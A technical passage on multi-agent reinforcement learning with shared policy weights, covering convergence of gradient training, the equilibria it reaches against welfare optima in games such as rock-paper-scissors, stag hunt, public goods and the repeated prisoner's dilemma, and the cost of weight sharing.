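In other words, each policy has a skill score within upper and lower limits, and if a policy does clearly better against copies of x than x itself does, its score is clearly higher than x's.

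Theorem 1 of Vadori and colleagues shows that, in an extended transitive game, a sequence of policies must be finite if each policy gains more than ε against copies of the one before. Each step raises T by more than δ, so if the scores span a range R, there are fewer than R/δ steps. If the sequence continues for as long as any such improvement exists, it ends at an ε-equilibrium, a policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The theorem also covers agents of different types, with V̂ in place of J and a shared equilibrium as the result.

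In the running game, an agent that lowers its probability p of cooperating from x to y gains x − y, whatever the other agent does. The score T = −p therefore works with δ = ε, and the skill it measures is defection. Scores run from −1 to 0, so with ε = 0.05 there are fewer than 20 improving steps.

Rock-paper-scissors has no such score, because T would have to rise at every switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The same contradiction ruled out an objective for this game.

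### Improving steps and gradient steps

The theorem assumes that training finds an improvement larger than ε whenever one exists. A gradient step changes the policy only slightly, so it can fail to meet this assumption. At p = ½ in the running game, a step of size 0.1 lowers p by about 0.0125 and gains 0.0125 against the old policy. Switching to pure defection would gain 0.5. With ε = 0.05, the gradient step gains too little to count as an improvement, although the policy is far from an ε-equilibrium.

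Vadori and colleagues nevertheless apply the theorem to gradient updates that each gain more than ε, and conclude that such a run ends at an ε-shared equilibrium. The proof supports this only if the run ends because *no* policy would gain more than ε, but a run can also end because the next gradient step is too short to gain that much. This difference is harmless in the running game, where the short steps add up and p keeps falling. It matters in the game with the closed door, which is extended transitive with the agent's own return as the score. There, gradient training can stop in front of the door even though opening it and pressing the good button would gain 2.

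Training can also converge in games that aren't extended transitive. Hawk-dove isn't, because switching to hawk gains 1 if everyone plays dove, and switching to dove gains 1 if everyone plays hawk. T would have to rise both from dove to hawk and from hawk to dove, which is impossible. An algorithm that always jumps to the best reply alternates between the two, but with a step size of 0.1 on the hawk probability, the policy's distance from the equilibrium at ½ shrinks by a fifth at every step. Hawk-dove also has a potential, so a game can have a potential without being extended transitive.

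Vadori and colleagues' later paper on currency dealers addresses the gradient algorithm more directly. They derive convergence rates for policy gradient on a shared policy, again assuming transitivity and holding the behaviour of the dealers' customers fixed. They note that no known algorithm is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in general-sum games with many players and continuous states and actions, which is the kind of game they simulate.

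### Transitive and cyclic games

Extended transitivity generalises an idea from zero-sum games. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if the result of v against w is a difference in ratings,

J(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

The own effect is then the gradient of f against any opponent, so training against one fixed opponent works as well as self-play. Self-play has an advantage when the result is an S-shaped function of the rating difference, as in the Elo system for chess. A small rise in rating helps a player who wins half their games about 25 times as much as one who wins 99%. Self-play keeps the opponent at the learner's level, where the gradient is largest.

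In a cyclic game, by contrast, each policy's wins and losses balance when averaged over all possible opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a disc game, where a policy is a point v in a disc and J(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. At a shared point the own effect is (v₂, −v₁). This is perpendicular to v, so a shared policy that follows it moves in a circle, as in the dial game.

"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and notes that few games are purely one or the other. Cycles often arise when players move at the same time or can't see the full state of the game, as in poker and StarCraft.

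### The outward spiral

In rock-paper-scissors it is possible to calculate the path exactly. Suppose that training adjusts the three action probabilities directly and follows the own effect, which is half of the summed update for two agents. Each probability then changes in proportion to that action's payoff against the current policy:

- rock: P(scissors) − P(paper)
- paper: P(rock) − P(scissors)
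- scissors: P(paper) − P(rock)

Let d be the difference between the current policy and the equal mix, and r its length. The update is always perpendicular to d and has length √3 · r. With infinitely small steps, the policy therefore circles the equal mix at a constant distance.

Each step is at a right angle to the line from the centre to the current policy, so a step of finite size moves the policy farther away from the centre. By Pythagoras, a step of size η multiplies the distance by √(1 + 3η²). For η = 0.1 this is √1.03, so the distance doubles in about 47 steps, while the policy circles the centre one and a quarter times. A network that starts at 35% rock and 32.5% each of paper and scissors reaches the edge of the allowed range, where one action has probability zero, after a little over 200 steps. It then keeps circling near the edges, dropping each action in turn.

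Smaller steps only slow the spiral. With η = 0.01, the distance from the centre takes about 4,600 steps to double. If the trainer shrinks the steps quickly enough, the distance stops growing, but it never falls, because no step has a component towards the centre.

Martin and Sandholm cite a 2019 result by Mertikopoulos and Zhou that gradient play converges in monotone games. A game is monotone if the change in the update between any two points has a zero or negative component along the line from one to the other. In rock-paper-scissors that component is always zero, so the game is monotone, but plain gradient play does not converge. The guarantee therefore needs a stricter condition that rules out a zero component.

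### What the remedies change

Several changes to the algorithm can counter the spiral. The table shows their effect in rock-paper-scissors near the equal mix, again with a step size of 0.1.

| Update | Distance from the equal mix |
|---|---|
| Plain own effect | doubles in 47 steps |
| With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1 | halves in 47 steps |
| Optimistic | halves in 44 steps |
| Against the policy from one step earlier | doubles in 18 steps |

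**Averaging over time** keeps the training the same, but the trainer keeps the average policy instead of the last one. Each step changes an action's probability by η times its payoff against the current policy. So over T steps, an action's payoff against the average policy is the total change in its probability divided by ηT. A probability can't change by more than 1, so after 200 steps with η = 0.1, no action earns more than 1/20 against the average policy, even though the current policy has almost reached the edge.

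The simple sum no longer works once the policy meets the edge. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average policy still converges in a family of rock-paper-scissors games with three or more actions and unequal stakes, for almost all starting points and large enough constant step sizes. The best reply's advantage over the average shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. It is surprising that large steps work, because they drive the current policy outwards faster.

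In a one-shot game, a trainer can play the average policy by storing the old neural networks and drawing one at random for each game. Averaging the networks' weights would not give the same policy. Averaging policies has a weaker guarantee outside two-player zero-sum games. Ge and colleagues recall that if no agent would have done better by playing a single fixed action throughout, the averaged play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Such an equilibrium may require the players to coordinate their actions, so it need not be a Nash equilibrium.

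**Entropy regularisation** adds a bonus to each agent's return, equal to τ times the entropy (randomness) of its policy. In rock-paper-scissors the bonus pulls the policies towards the equal mix, and it stops the spiral if τ is larger than about half the step size. The bonus usually moves the equilibrium too. In the running game the update with the bonus stops at p = 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)), so with τ = 0.5 the agents still cooperate 12% of the time. They do so only because the bonus rewards randomness, and the incentive to defect is as strong as before.

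A trainer can avoid the shift by weakening the bonus over time. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) does this for zero-sum games with several states. Each iteration evaluates the current pair of policies exactly, then solves a small regularised game in every state to get the next pair. Without regularisation, this kind of iteration is known to cycle. Li proves that with a suitably shrinking bonus, the method converges to equilibrium from a fixed starting policy, and the error falls by a constant factor per iteration. The proof doesn't cover policy-gradient steps, because the method solves for an equilibrium at every state.

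Another way is to penalise the policy's distance from a reference policy that itself moves. If training settles and the reference catches up, the penalty vanishes, so the policy has settled at an equilibrium of the original game. *GARIP* (2026) uses a running average of the policy as the reference and compares this with using a snapshot renewed at intervals. In tests that included Connect Four and Othello, both were far more robust than a fixed reference or no reference. At conventional settings, training collapsed in none of 40 runs with the running average and in 10 with the snapshot, but across all the settings tested, the collapse rates were statistically indistinguishable. The paper proves convergence only when training starts near the equilibrium.

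**Optimistic updates** use the last two gradients to predict the next one. If v is the current gradient and v′ the previous one, the step is η(2v − v′). On a circular path, the prediction turns the step slightly inwards. When the policy stops moving, v equals v′ and the correction disappears, so the fixed points stay the same. In the running game, with direct steps on p, the own effect is always −1, so the step is unchanged and the network still learns to defect.

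**Play against stored copies** prevents the learner from forgetting how to beat old policies, but it can make the spiral worse, as the last row of the table shows. An old opponent is at an earlier point on the circle, so a small gradient step against it points further outwards.

The classical version, fictitious play, replaces the small step with a full best reply to the average of all earlier policies. Suppose a shared policy starts with rock and switches action whenever two replies are equally good. It plays paper twice, then cycles through scissors, rock and paper, playing each three times in a row. The current policy never settles, but the average approaches an equal mix of the three. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the average converges for every game in the family they study, however the algorithm breaks ties. The guarantee depends on full best replies, so it does not automatically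 apply to gradient steps against a store of old networks.

### When proofs for separate learners carry over

Most convergence theorems concern two learners with separate weights. Some still apply to a shared network, because two learners in a symmetric game will always make the same update if they start with the same weights, use the same rule and compute exact gradients. Lazarsfeld and colleagues call this symmetric learning and follow a single policy, so their results cover shared policies directly. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses the same argument for a game between a language model and an opponent, although the game isn't symmetric as a whole. The two players' gradients match whenever their policies are equal, so one sequence of policies is enough to track both players.

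By this argument, the guarantees in *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* (Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) also apply to a shared policy in a symmetric zero-sum game. The paper studies natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly the weights affect the action probabilities. In its versions of the method, which add entropy regularisation or optimism, the current weights converge without averaging. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general way to turn guarantees about averages into guarantees about the current policy. Like the first paper, it treats the learners as separate, and its rate carries over to one shared policy under the same conditions.

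Pattathil and colleagues also show that a policy can converge while its weights do not. Adding the same number to every input of a softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the standard natural gradient update with an entropy bonus can keep doing this forever. In their example with one agent and two actions, the best policy takes the better action 73% of the time. When they limited the weights to a fixed range, as programmers often do for numerical safety, both weights reached the same limit and the policy chose each action half the time. Their modified update removes the drift and finds the best policy.

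Other proofs require one learner to adapt much more slowly than the other, so that the slow one looks almost stationary. Pattathil and colleagues list several of these proofs for zero-sum games with many states. Such proofs can't apply to a shared network, because both copies change at the same speed.

Sampling noise also limits the comparison, because it makes separate learners' weights differ even when they start out identical. In hawk-dove, for example, a proof that separate learners end up as one hawk and one dove would not establish where a shared network ends up.

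## When does the equilibrium differ from the welfare optimum?

When training settles at a symmetric equilibrium, another shared policy may still give every agent a higher return. Where the own effect is zero, the welfare gradient 2(∇₁J + ∇₂J) reduces to 2∇₂J. So if the copies still affect one another's returns there, some small change to the shared weights would raise every agent's return, but own-return training will not make that change. In hawk-dove, for example, the network settles at an average return of 0.5, although it would get 1 by never playing hawk.

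The two rules can also differ before they reach a fixed point. With a single weight, the difference depends only on k, the cross effect divided by the own effect. The welfare gradient is (1 + k) times the own-return update.

| k | Example | Welfare gradient, compared with the own-return update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both agents always receive the same return | Same direction, twice as strong |
| 0 | The agents don't affect each other | Identical |
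| −½ | The running game with a gift of 0.5 | Same direction, half as strong |
| −1 | Zero-sum games | Zero |
| −3 | The running game | Opposite direction, twice as strong |

In many games, k changes with the policy, so the rules may agree early in training and conflict later. When the network has several weights, the own and cross effects can also point in unrelated directions.

### When all agents receive the same return

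If both agents always receive the same return, the own and cross effects are equal, so both credit rules increase the average return. In a one-shot game, identical returns mean that the payoff table is symmetric about its diagonal.

It is less obvious that the top of this hill is an equilibrium. A local optimum among shared policies rules out improvement by small changes that all copies make together, whereas a Nash equilibrium rules out improvement by a change of any size that one agent makes alone. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove that such an optimum is always an equilibrium under four conditions:

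- Every outcome gives all agents the same payoff.
- The numbers of agents and actions are finite, though an action may be a complete plan for a long game.
- Agents that share a policy are interchangeable in the game.
- The agents can use any mixture of actions, and the policy is a local optimum among all shared mixtures.

The proof starts from a policy under which one agent could raise the team's payoff by an amount g by switching to some action. Suppose each of the n agents instead switches to that action independently with a small probability ε. The probability that exactly one agent switches is about nε, while the probability that two or more do is of order ε². If ε is small enough, the team therefore gains about nεg, so the original policy was not a local optimum.

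This argument fails when the agents have different returns, because g then goes only to the agent that switches. In the running game, a lone defector from mutual cooperation gains 1, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. It is still the best shared policy, because a shared policy makes both copies defect with the same probability ε. Each copy then gains 1 with probability about ε, as the lone defector, and loses 3 equally often, as the victim, so its return changes by about −2ε on average. Emmons and colleagues left the prisoner's dilemma out of their experiments because giving both players the same payoff would remove the dilemma.

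They also prove a version for nearly equal payoffs. If the agents' payoffs differ by at most δ, no agent can gain more than a constant times δ by deviating alone, where the constant depends on the game. This bound doesn't help in the running game, where the payoffs differ by 4 whenever one agent defects, as much as any payoff in the table.

The proof also depends on the condition on mixtures. Suppose two agents each choose a number between −1 and 1 without randomising, and both receive x² + y² − 3xy. If both choose the same number x, each gets −x², so the best shared number is 0. Yet if one agent moved from 0 to 1, both would get 1. The proof doesn't apply because the network can only change the number itself, not move a little probability from 0 to 1. Emmons and colleagues warn of the same problem for policies that sample from a bell curve, which are common in robotics.

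Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. If two copies get 10 for both choosing red, 1 for both choosing blue and 0 for a mismatch, both credit rules lead to blue whenever the probability of red starts below 1/11. Emmons and colleagues tested a standard local search on randomly generated team games with two to five players. A single run found the best known shared policy up to 93% of the time in small games with random payoffs, but as rarely as 24% of the time in harder cases. The best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time. For a team, then, restarting training from different points helps more than changing the credit rule.

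### When one agent's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, every shared policy has a welfare of zero. Every shared policy, including the equilibrium, is therefore a welfare optimum, so crediting each agent with its own return does not reduce welfare.

A small departure from zero-sum is enough to change this. Suppose two agents compete for a prize, and an agent that makes effort x against an opponent's effort y gets

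J(x, y) = x − y − x²/20.

The first two terms represent the contest, which is zero-sum, and the last is a penalty for effort. The own effect is 1 − x/10, so training raises effort until x = 10. The contest is then a draw, and each agent's return is −5. If neither agent made any effort, the contest would also be a draw, but each agent's return would be 0.

Lowering the cost of effort increases the loss. If the cost falls to x²/40, the agents raise their effort to 20 and each gets −10. The game is now closer to zero-sum, but own-return training does more damage because the agents raise their effort further before the added cost outweighs the gain. Only a limit on effort would prevent this.

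### A good equilibrium that training misses

In the running game no equilibrium is good for the agents, but own-return training can also miss a good equilibrium even when one exists. The usual example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 and a hunter can catch one alone. The stag is worth 4 to each hunter but gets away unless both hunt it.

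| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to hare would lower their own return from 4 to 3. It is also the best outcome. There is another equilibrium in which both hunt hares and get a return of 3 each.

If the shared network chooses stag with probability p, the own effect is 4p − 3 and the cross effect is 4p. Own-return training therefore increases p only when p is above 3/4. The welfare gradient is proportional to the sum of the two effects, 8p − 3, so following it would increase p whenever p is above 3/8.

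| p | Own effect | Cross effect | Sum | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.2 | +0.8 | −1.4 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | +3.2 | +3.4 | 3.16 |

An untrained network usually starts near p = ½, where the two updates push p in opposite directions, so own-return training leads to hares and sum-of-returns training leads to the stag. During own-return training, the average return first falls to 2.44, at p = 3/8, and then recovers to 3.

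Partial credit for the other agent's return lowers the threshold. With weight w on the other's return, training moves toward stag when p is above 3/(4 + 4w). A network that starts at p = ½ therefore requires a w of more than ½, while one that already chooses stag four times out of five requires no credit for the other's return. The required weight depends here on where training begins, whereas in the running game it is 1/3 from every starting point.

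Welfare credit can also miss the optimum. Starting from p = 0.2, it too leads to both hunters hunting hares, because the other hunter is so unlikely to help that hunting the stag more often lowers the average return. The problem is worse in larger groups. If ten hunters must all take part to catch the stag, own-return training leads to stag hunting only when it starts above p = 0.97, and the welfare gradient only when it starts above 0.75. Starting from p = ½, both rules end with everyone hunting hares.

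### The gap grows with the number of agents

A public-goods game separates the effect of group size from the difficulty of coordinating. Each of n agents may pay 1 into a common fund. The organiser multiplies the fund by 1.5 and divides it equally among all agents, whether they paid or not. An agent that contributes gets back 1.5/n of its payment, so contributing changes its own return by 1.5/n − 1.

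| Agents | Own effect | Cross effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| 10 | −0.85 | +1.35 | +0.5 |
| 100 | −0.985 | +1.485 | +0.5 |

With two agents, this is the running game with payoffs a quarter the size. As the group grows, each contributor gets back less of its own contribution, so the update pushes harder against contributing. If everyone contributes, each agent still gains 0.5, whatever the size of the group. At the equilibrium nobody contributes, so the total return is lower than under full contribution by 1 for two agents and by 50 for a hundred.

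The network still learns to contribute nothing unless training gives enough weight to the others' returns. This minimum weight also rises with the number of agents, from 1/3 for two agents to 0.63 for ten, and approaches 2/3 in very large groups.

Full welfare credit solves the problem on average but makes learning noisier. Suppose 100 agents each contribute with probability ½. One agent's contribution raises the total return by 0.5, but the random choices of the other 99 add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5. Under own-return credit, contributing lowers the agent's return by 0.985, and the noise from the others' choices has a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Own-return credit therefore gives a much clearer signal in a large group, but here it trains agents not to contribute, even though contributing is best for the group.

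### Crowds: mean-field games and mean-field control

A single agent has almost no influence on a very large crowd. Mathematicians describe such a crowd by its mean field, which is the distribution of agents over possible states, for example how many people stand at each point of a square. An agent's return then depends on its own behaviour and on the mean field.

The solution to a mean-field game is an equilibrium, a policy that is best for one agent while the distribution stays fixed and that produces this same distribution when everyone follows it. In mean-field control, a planner chooses a policy for the whole population, taking into account that a new policy changes the distribution. The planner maximises J(θ, θ), whereas at an equilibrium θ maximises J(·, θ). Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics*, point out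 that the two problems generally have different solutions even when the costs and dynamics are identical.

The firms in Martin and Sandholm's market game are such a crowd. Suppose every firm has a cost of 0.5 per unit, the average in their test. At the equilibrium, total output is 0.83, the price is 0.5 and no firm makes a profit. If the firms produced half as much, the price would be 1.25 and each would earn about 0.31. But this measure of welfare counts only the firms, since they are the agents in training. Buyers pay a much lower price at the equilibrium, so a trainer who also cares about buyers has reason to prefer the equilibrium.

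*Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems* (2021), by the same three authors, presents a single learning algorithm that can find either kind of solution. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected future cost of each action in each state, and it also keeps an estimate of the crowd's distribution. The algorithm follows one representative agent instead of observing the crowd, because at a solution this agent has the same distribution as everyone else. After each move, it shifts the crowd estimate towards the agent's position, and the table entry towards the cost just incurred plus the lowest expected cost from the next state.

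The table and the crowd estimate have different learning rates. If the crowd estimate changes slowly, the table can learn the best reply to an almost fixed crowd. The crowd estimate then drifts towards the behaviour this reply produces, and the process ends at the equilibrium. If the crowd estimate changes quickly, it adjusts to each new policy almost at once, and the algorithm approaches the planner's optimum.

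In the paper's test, agents move along a line. Each agent's cost rises with its speed, its distance from a target at 0.6 and its distance from 1.5m, where m is the crowd's average position. The cost also includes 5m², which no agent can change alone. This term therefore has no influence on the equilibrium, but it gives the planner a reason to keep m small. The paper's formulas put the average position at 0.8 in the equilibrium and at about 0.05 in the optimum. Leaving aside random jitter and the movement needed to correct it, each agent's cost per unit of time is 3.26 at the equilibrium and 0.16 at the optimum.

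Angiuli and colleagues ran the algorithm for 80,000 episodes with learning rates that fell as powers of the number of episodes or visits. The learned policy came close to the equilibrium with exponents of 0.55 for the table and 0.85 for the crowd estimate, and close to the optimum with exponents of 0.65 and 0.15. The second run oscillated more, and its crowd estimate changed too fast to meet a standard condition for convergence, so the result for the optimum is supported more by the numerical test than by theory.

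Angiuli and colleagues' result is compatible with what happens under shared weights, where all the other agents adopt each new policy immediately and own-return training still seeks the equilibrium. A crowd that adapts quickly isn't enough to reach the optimum. In the basic form of their scheme, any point where both the table and the crowd estimate stop changing is an equilibrium, whatever the learning rates. For the optimum, they define the cost of an action differently, using the crowd that would form if everyone took that action in that state.

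The fast crowd estimate has a similar effect. Near the end of the run, each observation moves the estimate about 18% of the way towards the agent's own position, compared with less than 0.01% in the equilibrium setting. When the agent moves, the crowd that determines its cost moves too, so the cost it learns from includes at least part of the cross effect, which own-return credit leaves out.

### What sharing one policy costs

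Even the best shared policy may be worse than separate policies for each agent. Suppose two agents succeed only if exactly one of them acts. Two identical copies behave differently at most half the time, as in hawk-dove, so they succeed at most half the time. Two separate policies, one that always acts and one that never does, would succeed every time.

Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis that each choose between two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they choose the same group. A shared policy does best when each taxi chooses by its own coin toss, which earns 1.5 on average. This is also an equilibrium, since neither taxi can do better by changing only its own policy. Both taxis always receive the same return, so sum-of-returns credit would end at the same policy, and the loss of 0.5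 from the maximum of 2 comes entirely from sharing the policy.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that sharing weights can fail when several very different joint behaviours earn high rewards. Their simplest case is the XOR game, in which two agents succeed only by choosing different actions. Fu and colleagues prove that a shared policy cannot learn the optimum of this game, and that policy gradient with separate policies can. If each agent must choose a different task, a shared policy's maximum success rate falls as agents and tasks are added, from 22% with three of each to 9% with four of each.

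Sometimes the credit rule and weight sharing both cause losses. Suppose that either of two guards can raise an alarm. Raising it lowers that guard's own return by 1, and the alarm adds 2 to each guard's return, whether one or both raise it. If each guard raises the alarm with probability p, the effect of raising it on a guard's own return is 1 − 2p, so own-return training settles at p = ½. The best shared policy has p = ¾, but making one guard responsible gives a higher total return than any shared policy.

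| Game | Own-return training from p = ½ | Best shared policy | Best pair of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running game | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Taxis | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Guards | 1 | 1.125 | 1.5 |

The entries are average returns per agent. Changing the credit rule can at most close the gap between own-return training and the best shared policy. In the game with the guards, that gap is 0.125 out of a total gap of 0.5, so the trainer would gain more by letting the guards use different policies.

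Emmons and colleagues give a test for when agents in a team game could do better with different policies. Outside certain degenerate games, small, different changes to several agents' policies can improve on a locally optimal shared policy if and only if that policy randomises. At least two agents must change, because the shared policy is already an equilibrium and no agent can gain by changing alone. The best shared policy they found randomised in 36% to 60% of the games with random payoffs, depending on the numbers of players and actions, and in none of the games where the highest payoff required everyone to choose the same action.

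Even when agents could earn more by following different policies, randomising a shared policy isn't always worthwhile. In another of their examples, ten robots each earn 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Robots sharing one policy could try for the higher reward by mixing b and c, but they would succeed at most 39% of the time. The best shared policy is to always choose a, which earns only slightly less than the higher reward.

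In practice, sharing weights often helps teams. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) found higher average returns with sharing in every group of environments except the small matrix games, although the averages did not differ significantly. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports larger differences in StarCraft battles. On one difficult map, the median win rate was 90.6% with shared weights and 13.0% with separate ones. On an easy map, both were above 99%. The upper limit of ½ for identical copies doesn't apply here because the units see different parts of the field.

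Copies that see the same thing can also choose different actions without separate weights. In XOR games, a shared policy that gives all copies the same input and always takes the most probable action fails every time, because all the copies make the same choice. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) compares two ways to avoid this. An existing method makes the agents choose in a fixed order, with each choice depending on those before it. The paper's own method applies structured random masks inside the shared network, and also works when the number of agents changes. Both methods succeeded 100% of the time on the versions of the game they had trained on.

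## What changes when the game is repeated and agents remember?

In a repeated game, an agent's action can change what the other agent does later, and that response counts towards the own effect. In the two-move gift game, the prospect of repayment could make giving worthwhile, but repaying earned nothing, so training gradually eliminated it. In a game with no last round, every repayment can earn another favour, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium.

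Cooperation can last only if the agents' inputs don't reveal when the game will end. If the network's input shows that a round is the last, cooperating in it lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and the other agent has no later round in which to respond, so the update lowers cooperation in that round. Cooperating in the round before then earns nothing later either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The calculations below assume that two agents repeat the running game forever and that each agent's return is its average payoff per round.

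### A policy with two probabilities

The simplest policy with a memory depends only on the other agent's last move. It cooperates with probability p if the other agent cooperated and with probability q if the other agent defected. Game theorists call such policies reactive. One example is tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move (p = 1, q = 0).

Let r = p − q, the amount by which the other's cooperation raises the agent's own chance of cooperating in the next round. Suppose an agent cooperates in a fraction x of all rounds against a copy with probabilities p′ and q′. That copy then cooperates in a fraction q′ + r′x of the rounds, so the agent's return is

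1 − x + 3(q′ + r′x) = 1 + 3q′ + (3r′ − 1)x.

Cooperating still lowers the agent's own payoff by 1, but it now also raises the probability of receiving a gift of 3 by r′. It increases the agent's return if r′ is above 1/3, the same threshold that the weight on the other's return had to exceed for cooperation to be worthwhile in the one-shot game. The agent's own policy affects the formula only through x, so an agent with a longer memory could not do better than one that always cooperates or always defects.

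This gives the symmetric Nash equilibria among reactive policies:

- Both agents always cooperate, with p = 1 and q at most 2/3.
- Both agents always defect, with q = 0 and p at most 1/3.
- The agents use any p and q with r = 1/3. Each then gets 1 + 3q whatever it does, so neither can gain by deviating.

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of the cooperative condition as q ≤ 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other agent. Unconditional cooperation doesn't meet this condition because it leaves defection unpunished.

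### Along the welfare gradient or straight against it

When both copies use the same policy, both cooperate in the same fraction s of rounds. Since s = q + rs,

s = q/(1 − r).

An agent that raises its own p acts differently only after the other has cooperated, which happens in a fraction s of rounds. Raising q matters in the remaining 1 − s. Each additional act of cooperation also has an echo. It raises the other's chance of cooperating in the next round by r, which raises the agent's own chance in the round after that by r². Adding up the echoes 1 + r² + r⁴ + … gives 1/(1 − r²). The own effect on p and q is therefore

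∇₁J = (3r − 1)/(1 − r²) · (s, 1 − s).

Both components have the same sign as 3r − 1, so the update raises both probabilities when r is above 1/3 and lowers both when r is below 1/3. For any other benefit b and cost c, br − c replaces 3r − 1.

If both copies change together, the echoes also include the other copy's own additional cooperation, and they add up to 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r). Each agent's return is 1 + 2s, and its gradient is

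∇₁J + ∇₂J = 2/(1 − r) · (s, 1 − s).

The direction (s, 1 − s) is the same in both formulas, so own-return training moves exactly along the welfare gradient or exactly against it, depending on r. The table shows this for three policies with s = ½, where the effects on p and q are equal.

| (p, q) | r | Own effect | Cross effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | +0.625 | +1.875 | +2.5 |
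| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | −0.208 | +1.458 | +1.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

All three policies cooperate half the time and earn 2 per round, but training on each agent's own return makes only (0.8, 0.2) more cooperative, because the remaining two policies respond too weakly to what the other agent does. The cross effect, meaning the effect of one agent's cooperation on the other's return, is always positive, so training on the sum of returns would make all three policies more cooperative.

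The alignment holds whatever weights produce p and q. All of a neural network's weights act through these two probabilities, so the network changes the two gradients in the same way.

Even so, the update is not the gradient of any objective. Dividing the two formulas shows that the own effect of a small change in policy equals (3r − 1)/(1 + r) times the change it causes in s. This factor is ½ at r = 0.6 and −1/3 at r = 0.2. Suppose the policy follows a loop that raises s from 0.4 to 0.6 while r is 0.6, reduces r to 0.2 with s fixed, lowers s back to 0.4, and then restores r with s fixed. The own effects around this loop add up to 0.1 + 0 + 0.067 + 0 = 0.167, but they would add up to zero if the update were a gradient.

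The failure is milder than in rock-paper-scissors. The factor has a constant sign on each side of the line r = 1/3, so with a suitable choice of step size the update would be gradient ascent or descent on s. Training with small steps cannot cross the line, because the update is zero on it. The average return would therefore only rise or only fall during a run.

### Where training ends

If the trainer adjusts p and q directly in very small steps, their changes are in the ratio s : (1 − s), which equals q : (1 − p), so (1 − p)² + q² stays constant. The policy moves along an arc of a circle centred on tit-for-tat, towards more cooperation if r is above 1/3 and towards less if r is below 1/3.

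| Start (p, q) | End (p, q) | Cooperation at the end | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0.28) | 100% | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.45, 0.11) | 17% | 1.34 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.29, 0) | 0% | 1 |

An untrained network usually starts near (0.5, 0.5) and so learns to defect. Training on the sum of returns would follow the same circle in the opposite direction and end at (1, 0.71), where both copies always cooperate. This isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that always defected against that policy would earn 3.12 instead of 3.

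When training starts at (0.6, 0.4), cooperation falls only until the policy reaches the line r = 1/3. While the agents cooperate more than half the time, p falls faster than q, so they become less responsive and r shrinks. Once they cooperate less than half the time, q falls faster and r grows until defecting no longer pays.

The same mechanism can also stop cooperation from growing. A policy of (0.4, 0.02) has r = 0.38, so training at first makes it more cooperative. But since the agents rarely cooperate, q rises faster than p, and r falls to 1/3 when they cooperate in only 11% of rounds. The update raises cooperation where the other agent's responses already make cooperating increase an agent's own return, but it does not reward keeping those responses strong.

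If the starting values of p and q are chosen at random, the area of each region gives the chance of its outcome. Training ends in full cooperation about 20% of the time, partial cooperation 15% and full defection 65%.

A policy close to tit-for-tat becomes more forgiving as it trains. Something similar happens to agents with separate weights. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) gives conditions under which a population of gradient learners moves close to tit-for-tat while q stays at a small minimum. Before the population gets there, every agent would gain by raising q.

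### Remembering both moves

An agent can also take its own last move into account. Its policy then has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, where C is cooperation, D is defection and the agent's own move comes first). *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) uses adaptive dynamics, which models evolution by small mutations, to study how these probabilities change. The rate of change in its equation is again the own effect.

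They computed the direction of change at 6,561 evenly spaced policies, with a benefit ten times the cost. All four probabilities fall at 3,269 of these points (about half), all four rise at 1,424 (22%), and some rise while others fall at the rest. The copies' rate of cooperation with each other rises at 1,876 points (29%). Among reactive policies with the same cost and benefit, cooperation rises wherever r is above 0.1, about 40% of all combinations of p and q.

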